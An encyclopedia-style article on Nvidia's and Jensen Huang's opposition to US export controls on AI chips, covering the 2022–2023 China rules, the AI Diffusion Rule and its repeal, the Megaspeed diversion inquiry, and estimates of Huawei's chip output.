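# Nvidia and Jensen Huang's campaign against US export controls on AI chips

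## The US export controls on AI chips

Nvidia, a US company, designs the chips on which most large artificial intelligence (AI) models train and run. Since January 2025, Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, have argued publicly that US limits on selling those chips abroad weaken the United States and strengthen Chinese rivals, especially the electronics company Huawei. They object to restrictions on sales to China that date from 2022 and to a worldwide rule that the Biden administration issued in its last full week in office.

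The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia first sold them for video games, but they also suit AI because they do the same calculation on many numbers at once, and a neural network consists mostly of such calculations. The AI boom greatly increased demand for them. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $130.5 billion for the financial year that ended on 26 January 2025, up 114% from the year before. Data centres brought in $35.6 billion of the last quarter's $39.3 billion.

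The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on where these chips may go. Its main tool is the export licence, a government permit to send a controlled product to a given country or buyer. BIS defines controlled products by their technical characteristics, lists the destinations that need a licence, and sets a default decision for applications. A "presumption of approval" means officials grant the licence unless there is a reason to refuse it, and a "presumption of denial" means the reverse. US jurisdiction also covers many chips made abroad with American technology or equipment, which matters because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips.

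### The 2022 and 2023 controls on China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the broad restriction on AI chips for China in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and the machines China would need to make such chips at home. BIS revised the rule a year later in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and restated that its purpose was to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance. BIS argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could help China design and use better weapons.

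The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast at both calculation and communication with other chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow link between them wastes much of their speed. Nvidia therefore made a chip for China, the A800, with a slower link, and could leave its calculating speed unchanged. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives the A800's link speed as 400 gigabytes a second.

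In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed, the very one around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese products, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. What remained was a test of calculating speed, which BIS now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Shorter numbers make for quicker but cruder sums, and multiplying by the length evens this out. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more fell under the strictest control. Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip of 2023, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists 148 trillion for the H20, the chip that Nvidia designed for China after the revision. So:

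- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368, about half the threshold

The H20 also does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 296 × 8 gives 2,368 again.

The H20's TPP was about half the main threshold, but the 2023 rule also had a lower band, which the chip only narrowly avoided. According to Baker McKenzie, a law firm, BIS worried that a buyer could combine many small chips to match one banned chip, so it added a test of "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The lower band began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2, according to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was about 1% below the first limit. Its density was 2.9, by the figures in 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant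 H20 GPU for China has been delayed*, so the second limit didn't apply. Nvidia had plainly designed the chip to fit the rule. Because link speed no longer counted, it gave the H20 a link of 900 gigabytes a second, more than double the A800's.

The H20 calculates at about 15% of the H100's speed, which made it a poor substitute for training large models, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Memory speed matters more when running a finished model, because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token. TPP does not measure memory speed. The H20 came with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need, and could read it at 4.0 terabytes a second. The H100 reads about 3.4 terabytes a second, based on Nvidia's statement that its later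 H200 chip reads 4.8, or 1.4 times as much as the H100.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, an H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and only about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. Nearly all of its calculating power sits idle, and so would the extra power of an H100, which needs about 20.6 milliseconds for the same reading. The H100's extra power helps when an operator serves many users together, because one reading of the parameters then feeds many calculations. The H100 is also better at processing long prompts. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, rated one of the new chips for China over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. That must be the H20, since the other two chips had far slower memory. The BIS limits held back training models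 much more than running them, which became a serious matter once companies began to spend heavily on running them. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 and later decided to license the much faster H200.

In the 2023 revision, BIS also extended the licence requirement to more groups of countries, including the Gulf states, mostly with a presumption of approval. It applied the presumption of denial to companies with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies were located. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers, an issue also disputed in 2025. BIS answered that it shared the concern about an "unlevel playing field" and intended to keep the controls as focused as it could.

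### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025 BIS announced a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, soon known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Until then most countries could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. The new rule required one for every destination, with exceptions that sorted countries into three groups. The regulatory text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, names 18 exempt allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that "no restrictions" would apply to these countries, but the rule required the buyer to have its headquarters in the United States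 or one of the 18, and to certify once that it would not pass the chips to outsiders without permission.

The presumption of denial stayed in place for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Every other country got a cap. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted about 120 of these countries, including Poland, Israel, India and Singapore. BIS would presume approval until its licences for a country totalled 790 million TPP over 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse further applications. At 15,824 TPP per H100, that is about 50,000 H100s, the number in the White House's fact sheet. Because the cap was on computing power, a country that bought newer, faster chips would reach it with fewer of them. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

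Much could go to a capped country without touching the cap, however. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall under this exception. Large data-centre operators could apply for one of two kinds of approved status, and their chips did not count against the cap either, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms:

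- **Universal status** was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. They could build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, provided that they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries and put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs at home.
- **National status** was open to companies from any country without an embargo. It gave each company its own allowance in each country where it won approval, rising from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or from about 40,000 to 320,000 H100s.

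The limit of 50,000 GPUs per country applied only to buyers who had not been vetted. One approved national operator could install more than six times that many, so large buyers had a strong reason to seek approval. To qualify, operators had to report their chips twice a year, guard their buildings to a set standard and have no ties to the military or intelligence services of embargoed countries. They also had to show that they did not depend on advanced AI chips from companies based in those countries, which ruled out operators that relied on Huawei's AI chips.

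The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need permission to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. American and allied companies could still deploy such models outside the embargoed countries if they met security conditions. Models whose weights anyone can download were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best downloadable ones.

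Under the cap alone, a capped country that gathered its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s in one place could still have trained a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations. At their full rated speed, the chips would perform that many operations in about 23 days. A training run that reached 40% of that speed would take about two months. The cap would have constrained training later, as frontier models grew. BIS also required approved operators to get its authorisation before training models above the threshold in capped countries or renting computing power to companies from those countries for that purpose.

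The administration repeatedly cited two aims. The first was to stop diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a forbidden buyer, often through a third country. In BIS's announcement, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, spoke of "serious circumvention" by countries of concern. A cap limits how many chips can be diverted through any one country, even if smugglers aren't caught. The second aim was to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. Both aims reflected fears that powerful AI could be misused. The rule's preamble, which appears in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites US intelligence assessments that such AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

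The White House also wanted "the world's AI" to run on "American rails". Nvidia later said much the same when it attacked the rule. They disagreed about whether caps and vetting would achieve that goal or drive customers to another supplier.

The rule took effect on the day it was announced, but exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and eight months longer for some of the security requirements. Nvidia objected at once. Shortly before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the caps never came into force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule.

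### Nvidia's stake

Nvidia had a lot of money at stake in these rules, though much more in China than in the capped countries. In the financial year to January 2025, customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $25.0 billion of revenue, or 19%, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. All customers based outside the United States accounted for $53.0 billion, or 41%.

These figures come from a later recalculation. During the following financial year, Nvidia switched from counting sales by shipping destination to counting them by the customer's headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The new method includes chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres in other countries, so the 19% measures dependence on Chinese customers and overstates shipments to China.

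Of the $28 billion from foreign customers outside China, $23.6 billion came from companies in Taiwan, which was on the exempt list. Companies based elsewhere, including in the other 17 allies on the list, accounted for only $4.4 billion, about 3% of revenue. Nvidia's exposure to the caps was larger than this, because a chip's final user may be in a different country from the buyer, and sales to an American cloud company for a data centre in a capped country count as American revenue. Even so, the Diffusion Rule mostly threatened growth that Nvidia hoped for, whereas its business in China already existed. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter to 27 April 2025, a tenth of its revenue, even though the government began requiring a licence for the chip on 9 April, more than two weeks before the quarter ended.

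## Nvidia's case against the Diffusion Rule

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, issued two statements against the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. In one, he urged President Biden not to "preempt incoming President Trump" by enacting the policy. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions* prints that statement in full. Nvidia published the other on its blog after the rule was released. Finkle complained that officials had drafted the rule late and in secret, that it covered technology already found in gaming PCs, that it would push foreign buyers to other suppliers, and that it would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security".

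This bluntness was new for Nvidia. The company had usually left policy arguments to trade associations, according to Goldman (2025) in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*. It spent $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023.

### The statements of January 2025

Finkle called the rule a "last-minute" policy from an administration in its "last days in office". He also objected that officials had written more than 200 pages "in secret and without proper legislative review".

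He was right about the timing, but the rest of the complaint is weak. A 2018 law had delegated export controls to the president, acting mainly through the Commerce Department, so BIS did not need a new vote in Congress. Nvidia also knew the main provision early enough to fight it, since Finkle attacked the "country cap" by name while he was still asking Biden to hold back. And BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect at once but which the agency can amend after hearing comments. As Goldman notes, the comment period ran for 120 days, nearly all of them under Trump.

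The complaint about gaming PCs has some basis, since a fast enough gaming card can reach the threshold of 4,800 TPP. But the rule let each buyer in a capped country import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, enough for about 5,600 cards at the threshold and far more than any gamer or ordinary business would want.

Finkle had more independent support for his warning that the caps would drive customers to "alternative technologies". Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that capped countries would build supply chains outside US jurisdiction, and named Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as capable of doing so. Huang went further in a meeting with the House Foreign Affairs Committee in spring 2025, saying that unless the rule changed significantly, American chipmakers would be "forced to similarly retreat from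 the rest of the world", as they had from China. That was an exaggeration, because the rule exempted 18 allies, and in the capped countries a single approved operator could have installed up to 320,000 H100s by 2027. The milder prediction that some governments would look elsewhere is plausible, but nobody can check it because the caps never came into force.

The claim about security was the most sweeping and is the easiest to test against later events. To defend it, Nvidia had to show either that few chips were leaking to China through other countries or that the rule would not have stopped them. Reporters had already found leaks. Goldman cites a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report on an "underground network" that moved Nvidia chips into China, partly through sellers in Singapore.

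### Oracle, Microsoft and Anthropic

Like Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle criticised the rule. Oracle's *America Last* (2025) called it "simply incomprehensible and unworkable", but said that American industry did not oppose tighter controls as such. Both companies run data centres around the world, so the rule's limits on where operators could put their chips affected them directly.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took the other side in *Securing America's compute advantage*, published on 30 April 2025, which asked the Commerce Department to keep the rule and tighten it. Its main argument was that computing power doubles every two years, so a country cut off from new chips keeps falling further behind. Anthropic estimated that by 2027, training an AI model on older chips could cost ten times as much. At that rate of doubling, a tenfold gap takes more than six years to develop,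 so the estimate fits a country still using chips from about 2020. It would overstate the effect on China if Chinese chips kept improving.

Anthropic also pointed out that smugglers could split their orders among shell companies to stay below the yearly limit for licence-free purchases, which was worth roughly $40 million per buyer. Thirty shell companies could collect 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than a country's cap for three years. Anthropic wanted a lower limit, more money for enforcement, and larger allowances for countries that secured their data centres and signed agreements against smuggling. It also warned against delay, because Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of the 15 May deadline.

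Nvidia chose to answer Anthropic's colourful claims that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs with live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these as "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics". Both cases were real. TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies* describes a woman caught entering China with 202 Intel processors under a false belly, and two people whom Hong Kong customs officers arrested in 2023 over 70 "computer display cards" shipped with 617 pounds of lobsters. But Intel's processors are not AI chips, and the display cards may or may not have been fast enough to fall under the controls. The cases show that people smuggle electronics, but they are little evidence of how many AI chips reach China.

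Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company". Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia earns more when it can sell to more countries, and Anthropic benefits when Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek can't get chips. But Anthropic also acted against some of its commercial interests. It was quarrelling with a supplier, since its models run partly on Nvidia hardware. In September 2025 it also stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to Chhabra (2025), who testified for Anthropic in the Senate.

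### The withdrawal of May 2025

About a week before the deadline, news broke that the Trump administration would scrap the rule. A BIS spokesperson called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule", according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*. Nvidia's shares closed more than 3% higher that day.

The official announcement followed on 13 May. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, who headed BIS, ordered its staff not to enforce the rule. Huang welcomed the decision and called the rule a failure.

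On the same day, BIS published guidance restricting the purchase and use of Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. BIS reasoned that Huawei or its manufacturers had probably used American software or equipment to make the chips, which would have required a licence that nobody had obtained. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone who knowingly buys, uses, finances or repairs such a chip breaks US law, even outside the United States. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that this was a presumption, which a buyer could overcome by showing that the chip's makers had the necessary permission. BIS also promised not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip only to test it or take it apart.

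The first version of the press release had gone further, declaring that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Within days BIS replaced that sentence with a warning about the "risks" of using Chinese chips, but China's Commerce Ministry still called the measures "discriminatory". The softer wording matched the guidance better but did not change its legal effect. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), written after the change, still advised clients that the guidance amounted to a ban for companies of any nationality. Nvidia had warned that foreign customers would turn to Huawei, so it gained from Washington's threat against those who did as well as from the end of the caps.

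#### Eighteen months without a repeal

Although the press release announced a "rescission", the rule remained in the published regulations. In June 2025 Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce Department official, said she would advise a company to comply with the published text, and added, "Either fix it or don't," according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

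BIS tried to fix this in February 2026 by sending a final rule to the White House for review, but withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) records. Two months later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, ruled on the non-enforcement order at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the order not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Trump's Commerce Department was legally required to submit to Congress before applying it. Finkle had earlier accused Biden's officials of bypassing proper legislative review.

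Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in any country. The confusion apparently led some of them to wonder whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stopped enforcing this requirement as well. On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) explained that it had not, because the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) linked the guidance to concern that Chinese AI companies had obtained chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

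BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing that it would. The "much simpler rule" for the whole world never appeared. The repeal was part of a new rule on remote access and left a few provisions in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists among them worldwide US jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

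#### How much Nvidia's lobbying mattered

Several facts suggest that Nvidia influenced the withdrawal. The company attacked the rule early, Huang lobbied Congress in person shortly before the deadline, and BIS's complaints about complexity and innovation closely resembled Finkle's. But Oracle and Microsoft had made similar complaints, and the new administration would probably have opposed its predecessor's rule without Nvidia's urging. In his statement, Kessler rejected the Biden administration's "ill-conceived and counterproductive" policies as an imposition on the American people.

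Saudi Arabia and the UAE were also lobbying hard for looser limits, Axios reported, and Trump was due to visit both the following week. Soon afterwards, Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 of its most advanced chips to Saudi Arabia (Jackson, 2025, *NVIDIA CEO Huang Backs AI Diffusion Rule Repeal, Calls It 'A Failure'*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described competing factions inside the administration and suggested that the administration might want to trade access to chips for concessions in wider negotiations. A fixed cap for each country would have hindered such deals. BIS's complaint about "second-tier status" fits this explanation better than it fits Finkle's statements, which contain almost nothing about diplomacy.

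The treatment of the H20 is further evidence against giving Nvidia most of the credit. In April 2025, a month before it withdrew the rule, the administration began to require a licence for that chip, which halted sales worth billions of dollars a quarter. If Nvidia could have dictated policy that spring, it would surely have protected those sales first. Nvidia's lobbying probably helped, mostly because the White House already favoured what Nvidia wanted.

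### Diversion, Megaspeed and remote access

In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that Nvidia's chips were being diverted to China. Some members of Congress wanted a technical way to check. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be able to verify their location and exporters to report any that turned up in the wrong place. Nvidia opposed compulsory tracking, arguing that controls built into chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology.

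By December 2026 Huang had changed his position on both smuggling and the technology for locating chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that the effort needed government as well as industry. He also said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps to locate its chips. The system weakens any claim that location checks are impractical. Nvidia can still object to a legal mandate, but the argument for one is that smugglers will not volunteer for tracking.

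Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore that bought chips from Nvidia. US officials suspect a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, of spying for China, and reports of Jensen Huang's relationship with her contributed to his brief resignation in November 2026. (They are not related.) The known facts about the sales are limited:

- In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to a government timeline that Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, cites.
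- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its block list and stopped selling to it.
- Huang told senators that the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, where the company seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the boxes, according to Mollman.

The claims that Megaspeed sent chips to China and that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence remain unproven. Jensen Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was sending chips there, and that Nvidia was still investigating. Warren accused him of lying to investors and the public when he denied that chips were being diverted. He answered, "It was not a lie," because he had believed what he said.

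In its defence, Nvidia says that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, before anyone required it to. The government had not put Megaspeed on its blacklist, the Entity List, or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Gioino points out that this defence is stronger if officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 and never formally warned Nvidia. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025.

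But the defence depends heavily on what Nvidia believed, and Huang could say little about how it formed those beliefs. On 1 December he spent 11 hours in a closed interview with two House committees. Their Republican members reported that he did not know or could not recall how many chips Megaspeed had bought, what checks Nvidia had made, or why it had stopped selling. Two days later he gave the Senate the explanation about the boxes. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had conceded under oath in the House interview that some chips had been diverted to China, though nobody has established how many.

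These admissions undercut Nvidia's confidence in 2025 that diversion was not a problem, but they do not prove the Diffusion Rule would have solved it. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in June, so the rule would have caught at most the last few weeks of those sales. It might have done more about later customers, since large buyers in Singapore would have needed a licence or approved status, with regular reports on where their chips were. Small buyers would still have had the exemption that worried Anthropic. Finkle's "nothing" was too strong, and a claim that the rule left large gaps would have been easier to defend.

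Chinese companies could also use American chips without smuggling them, by renting computing power from a data centre in another country and training models over the internet. BIS's guidance of May 2025 warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew the resulting model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but it did not cover ordinary commercial work. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review that month warned that repealing the Diffusion Rule would leave cloud computing without any export control, and criticised BIS for discarding a working rule before it had a replacement. At the December 2026 hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

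The November 2026 rule addressed this gap. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the Huang scandal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

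The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of "an unacceptable risk of diversion". American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to all five countries. The Trump administration thus accepted part of its predecessor's reasoning, that chips can be diverted to China through friendly countries, but applied it to five of them instead of about 120.

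## Huang's argument that the controls help Huawei

On 21 May 2025, eight days after the Trump administration announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, Jensen Huang criticized the older restrictions on China. "I think, all in all, the export control was a failure," he told reporters at Computex, a technology fair in Taipei. His main evidence was that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had dropped from nearly 95% when Joe Biden took office to 50%, according to SpaceDaily's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025).

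Over the next eighteen months he developed an argument with four steps:

1. Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia's chips buy Chinese ones. "If they don't have enough Nvidia, they will use their own," Huang said of China's AI researchers, according to Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*.
2. Those sales, together with state support, speed up Chinese chipmakers' progress. Huang said the controls gave them "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development".
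3. Developers write their software for Huawei's chips. Huang said that China had half of the world's AI researchers, and that it mattered that its developers worked on Nvidia's systems "or at least on American technology".
4. Huawei exports a rival technology stack, meaning its chips together with the software and tools built for them, which users then find costly to leave. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," Huang said in remarks prepared for his House interview on 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) adds his warning that the restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to expand.

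Two days later, in his written Senate testimony, Huang said that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. That principle implies some rationing. The remaining dispute is over how far China's supply should lag behind America's and whether Huawei gains from the gap.

### What the market share shows

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market can fall while its sales there grow. Suppose Chinese companies bought 100 AI chips in 2021, 95 of them from Nvidia, and 400 in 2025, half of them from Nvidia. Nvidia's share would have almost halved, but its sales would have more than doubled, from 95 chips to 200. Its actual sales to Chinese customers were still large at that point.

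But the same example also helps Huang's argument, which is about Chinese chipmakers' growth more than Nvidia's losses. Their sales rise fortyfold, from 5 to 200. He would still have to show that the controls caused that growth, because a market that quadruples attracts new suppliers with or without controls.

Nvidia's share also depends on whether it is measured in revenue, chips or computing power, and Huang's reported remarks do not make clear which he meant. The controls had restricted Nvidia to slower chips such as the H20, and Huang complained at Computex that this had lowered its average selling price, according to TrendForce's *Jensen Huang* (2025). If he meant revenue, the lower prices would have cut Nvidia's share even if it had kept every customer.

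Nvidia's position then got worse. In June 2026 Huang called Nvidia's Chinese competitors "giants" in an Associated Press interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). That autumn Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that by the company's own data Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), points out that Huawei gave no figure or method, and Xu himself said Nvidia's share was hard to measure. By then Beijing was also steering companies towards domestic chips, so US policy was no longer the only cause of the decline.

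Chinese buyers have clearly moved towards Chinese chips, but it is much less clear that Huawei would have sold fewer chips if Nvidia had been free to sell more.

### Added computing power or lost sales for Huawei

Suppose Chinese companies want 100 chips and Huawei can make only 30. If Nvidia sells them 50, Huawei still sells all of its 30, and China ends up with 80 chips instead of 30. If Huawei can make 100, Nvidia's 50 chips replace 50 of Huawei's, so Huawei loses half its sales and China still ends up with 100 chips. Huang's argument holds only if China is in something like the second case, and most of his critics believe it is in the first.

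In 2026 the critics were right about the shortage. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. Xu said Ascend production fell far short of Chinese demand and urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. Another senior Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, said in September that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up. Huawei's smaller rivals also saw high demand. According to a Reuters report cited by Huxiu, the chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX doubled its shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to 100,000 and handed over chips it had meant to use itself.

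A company that already sells everything it makes can still benefit from a competitor's absence by charging more. Reuters reported in September that asking prices for the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newest chip with faster memory, had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to at least 250,000 yuan. The price of the cheaper 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. But Reuters attributed the increases to the rising cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so much of the extra money probably went to memory suppliers.

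The controls' effect on investment is a better reason to take Huang seriously. Chipmakers build factories for the customers they expect in several years, so even with a product sold out in 2026, they may build less if they expect Nvidia to return. But much of the money comes from the Chinese government, which wants independence from American suppliers whether or not they are willing to sell. Beijing kept promoting domestic chips after Trump agreed to H200 sales. Huang can reply that the controls had already convinced Beijing that it could not rely on Nvidia, but then renewed sales would do little to slow Huawei.

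### How many chips Huawei can make

The most detailed public estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which puts Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's figures are 4.5 million and 5.9 million. For 2026 Epoch AI worked from the supply of memory, the scarcest component, and asked how many chips each source could support:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
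|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

The total matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The smuggling figures are the weakest part, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative.

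Chip counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's chips are less powerful. Epoch AI therefore converts both companies' output into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of the estimate most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

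The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further and says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. The gap is huge, but this claim exaggerates it and is inconsistent with Epoch AI's figures. A hundredfold increase on 880,000 is 88 million, nearly four times Nvidia's output in 2026.

Huawei's output may even stall. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors made in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. Chinese companies had stockpiled the HBM before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Under an optimistic assumption about China's memory factories, it would reach the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than Nvidia's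 output in 2026.

Chipmaking equipment is the other limit. The United States and its allies keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, therefore fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Chinese replacements for those machines only after 2030.

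When Huang says that "the export control" failed, he treats several policies as one. The ban on Nvidia's better chips sends customers to Huawei, while the bans on memory and chipmaking machines limit what Huawei can sell them. Huawei's growth since 2022 is therefore poor evidence that the controls as a whole have helped it. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made competing with Nvidia "far harder, slower, and more expensive".

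### How good the chips are

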